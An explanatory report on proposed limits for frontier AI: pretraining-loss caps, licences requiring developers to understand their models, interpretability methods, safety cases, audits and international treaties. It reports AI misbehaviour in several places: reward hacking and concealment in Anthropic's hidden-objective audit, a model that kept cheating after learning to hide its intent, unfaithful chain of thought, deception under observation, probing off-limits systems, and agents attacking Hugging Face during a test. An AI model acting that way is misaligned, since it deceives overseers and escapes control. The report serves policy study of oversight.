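In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a basis for limits that all frontier developers would share. Developers can forecast this loss before a training run begins, whereas they can test a finished model only after training it. Pretraining loss also keeps falling after most benchmarks are solved, while a test that every new model passes provides little information.

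### Loss and perplexity

If a model gave probability *p* to the token that comes next in a text, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 2.30 |
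| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average, 1.15, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 3.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens. Developers measure the loss on text that the model did not see in training, so memorising the training text does not lower it.

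A good predictor is also a good compressor, because likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth needs three. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data, and most other methods as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

Individual skills can appear suddenly, because a program with one remaining error still fails. Loss averages over a huge number of predictions, and as training grows, many of them get slightly better, so the average falls smoothly. It also falls more and more slowly, because the model learns common patterns first and rare ones later. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives a formula fitted to earlier language models, in which *c* is the power of ten of the training compute (25 for 10^25 FLOP):

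loss = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156*c*) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512*c*)

Raising compute from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.135, and the next three tenfold increases lower it by 0.095, 0.067 and 0.047. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because no model can predict text perfectly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that these diminishing returns will eventually bring models with small compute budgets close to the best ones. A fixed limit on loss would then constrain many small developers too, so inspectors would have more companies to watch.

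A cap on loss, unlike a compute cap, does not weaken as pretraining becomes more efficient, because better algorithms and data also lower loss. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is below California's compute threshold.

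### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on source code from its own codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

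Developers would commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would also agree on common ways to test models and check each other's safety claims, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, but an agreement to slow down is easier to sustain if companies can see each other's progress.

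The new figures suggest there may be little time to set a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

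Researchers disagree about why loss fell so rapidly. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, the rapid fall may end once OpenAI has used these up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly a measurement artefact. Critics also note that OpenAI measures loss on code, which newer models see more of in training.

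Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare across developers, does not correspond to tests of particular abilities, and misses progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily solve the comparison problem with a shared set of test texts.

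Even on the same text, two models can have different average losses per token because they divide the text into tokens differently. If both have a total loss of 900 on a document, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their averages are 0.90 and 1.13. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by adjusting every model's score to a common token count.

Deciding which loss value is dangerous is harder. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

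### What OpenAI's statement leaves open

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

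The statement calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But it does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also gives no timetable.

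In a 2026 commentary on the statement, the education researcher Stephen Downes describes the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair as to its present effect, since no company has to change anything. The principles would restrict OpenAI only if it named a number and a milestone before its next model reached them. Otherwise it could choose a limit that its current plans already satisfy.

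Perplexity also does not measure ability "relative to people". Researchers found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, so human performance on that task is not a useful reference point. Developers or governments would still have to compare AI systems with people on real work to decide how far to let AI exceed human ability.

### Kaplan's reply

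On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model to its latest internal ones. Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare only how fast Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves fall. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, but gives three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

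Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using figures reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The models o1 and o3 were OpenAI's early reasoning models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
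| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is probably quite capable, but that a model with a higher loss may be too.

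This objection has strong support. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 much as OpenAI's had in 2024, and that large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both changes.

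The second drawback is that developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, for instance by changing how they train it or the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, and so never writes it. A single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

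An auditor would notice the missing Z, but subtler changes could be hard to distinguish from honest research. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether its loss falls sharply. This would require much more access than a published loss figure provides.

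The last drawback is that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning. They could train smaller models and use more reinforcement learning to make them more capable, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI similarly found that a training run had reinforced attempts to probe off-limits systems. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial. Developers also already use reinforcement learning heavily, so nobody knows how much more they would use it under a cap.

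Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures. One is capability after all training, which would cover reinforcement learning. The others are how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would verify the results, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Kaplan also thinks the measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period, for example by helping to decide which models are capable enough for the wait to apply.

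A score for finished models would show the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but developers could also lower it on purpose, and benchmarks saturate. The speedup from AI is even harder to use as a shared limit, because much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Rivals that agreed to such a limit would therefore have to trust the auditors' judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

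### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. The sample consists of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted this equation:

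ECI score = *a* + *b* × loss + *d* × release date

The fit finds the values of *a*, *b* and *d* that best match the 19 scores. The term with *b* describes how scores rise as loss falls, and *d* is the improvement over time that loss does not account for. Ivanov finds that *d* is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so the equation predicts that a model will score 6.9 points higher than one with the same loss released a year earlier. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores.

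The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. A cap on loss would reduce that to about 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the usual pace (95% interval 35% to 75%). A model starting at a score of 150 would reach about 177 after two years at the usual pace and about 164 under the cap.

Ivanov also measured loss separately on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and the choice of data made little difference to the result. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is misleading because it uses code, although the test did not include OpenAI's models.

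Nineteen models are a small sample, and models from the same company are not fully independent evidence. Ivanov tried several changes to the method. Some, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate considerably, but the original 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

The result is far from certain to apply to closed frontier models, as Ivanov stresses. Between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's score on Anthropic's index rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is more than three times Ivanov's rate. The jump included the one-time switch to reasoning models, whereas Ivanov's sample contained only reasoning models. But it still shows that a closed developer can advance very quickly at constant loss when it finds a good new method.

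Data from a world without a cap also cannot capture how developers would respond to one. They would move researchers and chips to post-training and inference, so progress might slow by less than half. It could also slow by more, because some of the gains that Ivanov attributes to time may come from training open models on the output of stronger closed ones, and a cap on every developer would hold back those stronger models too. Ivanov's claim that a cap would at most halve progress therefore holds only if the cap does not slow post-training itself.

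### Half the speed by one route

If Ivanov's estimate held at the frontier, each year under a cap would bring about half a year of progress. The interval implies a gain of three to eight months per year. Developers would have to keep to the cap for about two years to gain the extra year Amodei hopes for. Ivanov thinks halving the pace may be the right amount of slowdown.

The benefit of a cap depends heavily on when it applies. From 2023 to late 2025, a cap slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but left most of OpenAI's progress untouched. In 2026 OpenAI's loss is falling quickly, so a cap would restrict a more important route to progress. Capability does not follow loss closely in this period either. OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend but the capability indexes have not, and METR's researchers hypothesise that this may be because models differ in how well they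 use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

One advantage of a limit on pretraining loss over a ban on recursive self-improvement is that it applies to the resulting model whether people or AI systems did the research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of pretraining advances, made partly by AI, could come as soon as 2027. Developers could not use those advances to push loss below the limit. But AI systems could still improve post-training, and Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build smarter models despite the limit.

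Developers could also keep looking for better pretraining methods under the cap. The unused methods would form an overhang, so a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into pretraining algorithms as well. They support a cap even without this addition, because it would slow capability growth somewhat and create a standard that developers could later extend to post-training. They think this benefit outweighs the risk that the cap would replace better limits.

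Whether slower progress is also safer depends on how risky the other routes to capability are. Suppose each point of capability adds risk, and a point gained under the cap, mainly through reinforcement learning, adds *k* times as much as one gained today. At Ivanov's rates, the cap lowers the risk added each year if *k* is below about 1.9. But reaching any given level of capability would add *k* times as much risk as it would without the cap. If *k* is above 1, the cap lowers that total only if developers use the extra time to make reinforcement learning safer or to get better at monitoring what it produces.

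## Can a licence require developers to understand their models?

Limits on compute, capability and loss restrict how powerful a model can be, but a developer can satisfy all of them without knowing why its model behaves as it does. A licensing authority can require that knowledge by refusing a licence until the developer provides evidence that it understands the model. Like a capability threshold, this rule would apply however the developer made the model. However, it may be that no developer can provide this evidence.

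### At which stage could a licence apply?

A government that requires permission before training can stop a dangerous model from being trained. But at that point examiners can assess only the developer's plans, its security, a forecast of the training loss and what the developer learned from earlier models. They can inspect the weights once training ends, so the earliest point at which a developer can show that it understands the finished model is when it seeks permission to deploy it internally.

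Even a licence at that stage might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. The licence would also have to set conditions for testing, such as how well the developer must isolate its agents.

Requiring permission before release allows the most time to gather evidence, and it protects the public from misuse. But it comes too late to prevent harm a model does while only its developer can use it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

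Regulators would often be undecided about poorly understood models. A developer that needs a licence must wait until the regulator decides, but it could go ahead in the meantime if the regulator only had the power to block.

Anthropic's proposals are closer to a power to block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to require tests and audits, and to block or reverse the release of models that fall short. Anthropic's framework of the same name, published alongside the essay, would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

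In November Amodei said he wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment too, through "a well-defined administrative process" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. Developers could proceed without a licence unless the government objected.

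### Has the United States already introduced licensing?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on early government access to frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that nothing in its section on early access authorises a mandatory licence.

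Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. It responded by withdrawing both models for all users. They returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The legal basis for the letter is doubtful, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain". Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives only an answer, not the weights. The essay notes that Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy. But under its own rules, giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable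 code is not an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the original code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In early August, it reportedly completed the framework for early access but kept it secret. The organisation Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

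Critics from different political camps call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of prior approval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the sequence of events. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the text of the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". Just Security, an online law journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without authority from Congress.

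The critics describe the events of June and July more accurately. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its two best products overnight has good reason to wait for approval, whatever the order calls it. But a proper licensing law would set a public standard and a deadline, and allow appeals. Without these, a government can favour one company or punish another, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

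Neither the order nor the export letter required anyone to understand a model. The classified test measures cyber capability, and the 30-day period comes before release to partners, so it does not restrict what a developer does with the model internally. Still, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark like the classified test.

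A future licensing law may also have to satisfy the First Amendment. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a law should include protections for speech anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and seek a prompt court ruling. A licence that makes the developer prove that it understands its model reverses that burden, so courts might strike it down if they treated weights as speech.

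### What can researchers see inside a model?

When a model processes text, each of its neurons produces a number called an activation. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but they have to work out what they mean. Early work on language models found a few neurons that each responded to one recognisable idea and many that each responded to several unrelated ideas. A model can represent more ideas than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each idea.

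A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these combinations, which researchers call features. It approximates a list of activations, *x*, as a weighted sum of features *d*:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping most of the weights *f* at zero. A person or an AI system then reads the texts that activate a feature and gives it a name. Researchers can also strengthen a feature and watch what changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

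Features combine into circuits, which carry out steps of a computation. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes this example and how much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, it had found at most about 3%. It had traced only a small number of the millions of circuits it expected to exist.

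Researchers have since returned to single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. This avoids one source of error, because neurons are parts of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations and may omit something important.

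A probe is much simpler. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers and fit a formula to tell them apart. Running it on every answer the model gives then takes little computation. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are boring and they work. But researchers can only build probes for things they think to look for, and a probe may respond to something that merely accompanied dishonesty in their examples.

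Newer methods use AI to interpret AI. In December 2025, Anthropic researchers trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The answers are easier to read than a list of features, but someone must still check whether they are true.

Reading the chain of thought requires no knowledge of activations, and METR got most of its findings about the Hugging Face attack this way. But the chain of thought can leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Nanda expects the chain of thought to be more revealing on the hardest tasks, because a model probably has to write down intermediate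 results to solve them.

These methods can explain particular behaviours and sometimes change them, but they do not explain a frontier model as a whole. Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

### The search for a hidden objective

A licence would need evidence that interpretability finds faults in practice. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in 2025 (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), describes the best-known attempt to provide some. A "red team" gave a model the secret aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score answers during reinforcement learning.

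The red team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The team then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

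Four "blue teams" had three days to find out what was wrong. Three could inspect the weights and search the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts that tricked the model into revealing the aim.

The exercise supports giving inspectors deep access, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. The teams knew that something was wrong, so the exercise could not show how often they would have wrongly flagged a sound model.

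### Three ways to write the requirement

A legislature could require developers to make an effort to understand their models, to pass a test that detects faults, or to predict behaviour.

| Requirement | What the regulator checks | How a developer could comply without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The share of staff or compute spent on interpretability | Relabel other research |
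| Detection | Whether an approved method finds a serious fault | Adjust the model until the method finds nothing |
| Prediction | Whether forecasts of the model's behaviour come true | Extrapolate from similar tests |

A rule on how much effort developers put into understanding their models is the easiest to enforce, because auditors can check accounts and records of chip use. It would probably speed up research, but a company could spend the money, learn little and still receive its licence. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed any mandate to use interpretability because it was unclear what a law should require, and preferred that companies disclose how they use it. His five principles of November 2026 do not include a mandate either. Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it, so its reluctance to call for a mandate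 is good evidence that the methods are not ready for one.

### What a detection test would tell a regulator

Suppose that 5% of new models have a serious fault. A test detects 90% of the faulty ones and raises a false alarm for 10% of the sound ones. These are the results for 1,000 models:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No serious fault | 95 | 855 | 950 |
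| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 models that pass, 5 are faulty, or about 0.6%, which is roughly a ninth of the rate before testing. Of the 140 that fail, 45 are faulty, or about 32%. A regulator would therefore have to treat a fail as a reason to investigate, since a rule that destroyed every failing model would destroy 95 sound ones to remove 45 faulty ones.

Whether 0.6%, or about one model in 170, is low enough depends on the harm. That rate would be excellent if the fault were that a chatbot sometimes flatters its users, but high if the fault could cause a catastrophe.

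The result also depends on the assumption that 5% of models are faulty, and nobody knows the true share. If it were 30%, 4.5% of the models that passed would be faulty. Allowing retakes would also weaken the test. If developers could try five times and the errors were independent, 41% of faulty models would pass at least once. Even if only 5% of all models were faulty, the faulty share of those that passed would then rise to 2.1%.

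Retraining between attempts could be worse, because it might remove the signs the test detects and leave the fault in place. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down the intention but kept cheating. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping the test secret and limiting the number of attempts.

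To check whether a test catches at least 90% of faults, regulators need to try it on models with known faults. They have few natural examples, so they would have to plant faults. They would need at least 29, and the test would have to catch all of them, to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%.

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. In Anthropic's exercise, the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A fault that emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning would leave no such description. Planted faults are also limited to those someone thought of. But a planted fault could also be harder to find, since a red team may hide it more thoroughly than ordinary training would.

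If a test caught 90% of planted faults but only 20% of natural ones, a model that passed would still have a 4.5% risk of a natural fault, barely below the 5% risk before the test. A regulator relying on the 90% figure would put the risk at 0.6%.

### Could a developer predict its model instead?

A rule requiring developers to predict their models' behaviour comes closest to requiring understanding. The regulator would choose situations the developer had not tested, the developer would file forecasts of what the model would do in them, and the regulator would then run the model and compare the results with the forecasts.

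If a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, a developer that always forecasts good behaviour will be right 99% of the time without understanding the model. The regulator should therefore include situations in which the behaviour is hard to guess, and compare the developer's forecasts with those of someone who has seen only the model's past answers. It could also ask the developer to predict how the model will behave when a particular feature inside it is strengthened or removed, since correct predictions would show some knowledge of what causes the behaviour.

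Forecasts of how a single model will behave may still fail for a group. A developer could understand one agent quite well without foreseeing how hundreds would cooperate, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator would have to test agents in groups and give them the same tools and time they would have when deployed.

No developer could pass a demanding version of this test today, so a licence that required passing it would in effect ban new frontier models. People who want development to stop may welcome that. A regulator could instead require good forecasts only for a few dangerous kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to escape a test environment, and extend the list as methods improve.

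### Amodei and Nanda on deception

Amodei bases his case for interpretability on the weakness of purely behavioural tests. A deceptive model will behave well when its developers are watching, so he compares questioning it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet that this would exist within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. He also feared that very powerful AI would arrive first, and this was a reason to buy time.

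Nanda once held a similar view but now thinks it judges behavioural tests and interpretability by different standards (*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, 2025). Both are unreliable. Nanda notes that interpretability tools make errors, and that researchers have no independent record of what a model is "really" thinking to check them against. To show that a model is not deceptive, researchers would also have to prove that they had missed nothing, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

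One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations address small pieces of a model and account for perhaps 20–50% of those pieces. If that is right, the suggestion is far from practical.

Nanda still wants more interpretability research. In an interview excerpted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says this research cannot guarantee that a model is not deceptive, but he does not think anything else can either. He recommends using a range of imperfect methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he explains that his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now works on tasks where it can check whether a method helps.

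The two men disagree less than the title of Nanda's post suggests. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems, whereas Nanda denies that anyone will get close to certainty about superintelligent systems. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough meaning of "high reliability", and a method could detect most problems while falling far short of that. Nanda also says he could be surprised, because he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

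Nanda's portfolio has a clear advantage over a single scan as a licence requirement. If a model in the earlier example passed two tests whose errors were independent, its risk would fall from 0.6% to less than 0.1%. If both tests missed the same faults, the second would not reduce the risk further. Interpretability is valuable in such a portfolio because it probably fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do.

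### Safety cases

A licence could also require developers to show that a model is safe enough, but let them decide how. They could do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even without them, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Only the argument about good behaviour depends directly on understanding the model. The developer of a weak model can argue inability, but since the Zero Energy results, developers of frontier models can no longer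 do so for cyberattacks. Most leading developers would have to rely on controls.

A safety case makes a developer state its assumptions so that others can challenge them. But the case holds only if every claim it depends on is true. If it depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the plane's recent safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. AI developers face a similar temptation, because they write the case for a product they have already paid to build.

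### Audits and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors can check a developer's argument, provided the developer cannot choose a lenient auditor. Under Anthropic's June framework, each developer would publish a risk report every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that a system of ratings and assignments would discourage companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. In November Amodei added that auditors should stage cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

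A periodic audit still depends largely on what the company hands over. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators embedded in the company could look for what it left out.

Apollo Research gives three reasons to place evaluators inside companies. A model can do harm during internal use, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the OpenAI incident supports its case. An evaluator who could talk to both the team that saw the agents' messages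 in May and the leaders who handled the July outage might have connected the two events.

According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. Evaluators can report that a developer doesn't understand its model, but they cannot supply that understanding. They also face the same shortage of methods as everyone else. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

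### When a weak test is worse than none

A poor test can do harm if people trust it. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 5% chance of a serious fault and adds safeguards that would stop 80% of the resulting disasters, leaving a 1% risk. The model then passes the test that catches only 20% of natural faults. The risk falls to 0.9% if the developer keeps its safeguards, but rises to 2.2% if it relaxes them so that they stop only half of the disasters.

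Competition would push developers to relax their safeguards, because these cost money and slow down research. A regulator might loosen its conditions too, since strict ones are hard to justify for a model that has passed an official test. The law could guard against this by letting the regulator add conditions to a licence when a model fails the test, but not remove any when a model passes until the test has been shown to detect faults that nobody planted.

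## Could states agree on limits and verify them?

A licence binds only the developers that one government can reach, so a company elsewhere could still build a dangerous model that the United States refused to license. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up. A longer pause needs a wider agreement, and each state will want evidence that the others are complying.

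### Three designs for an agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, with the caps built into the chips. Belfield's proposal copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

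| | Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Hard caps (Aguirre) | Nuclear-style bodies (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Single countries first, with treaties later | States that want advanced AI chips |
| What is forbidden | Large training runs, and research that makes general AI more capable | Training or running AI above the caps | Moving advanced chips outside the inspected system |
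| Who inspects | A joint technical body, plus separate American and Chinese teams | Regulators, working largely through chips and chipmakers | An international AI agency |
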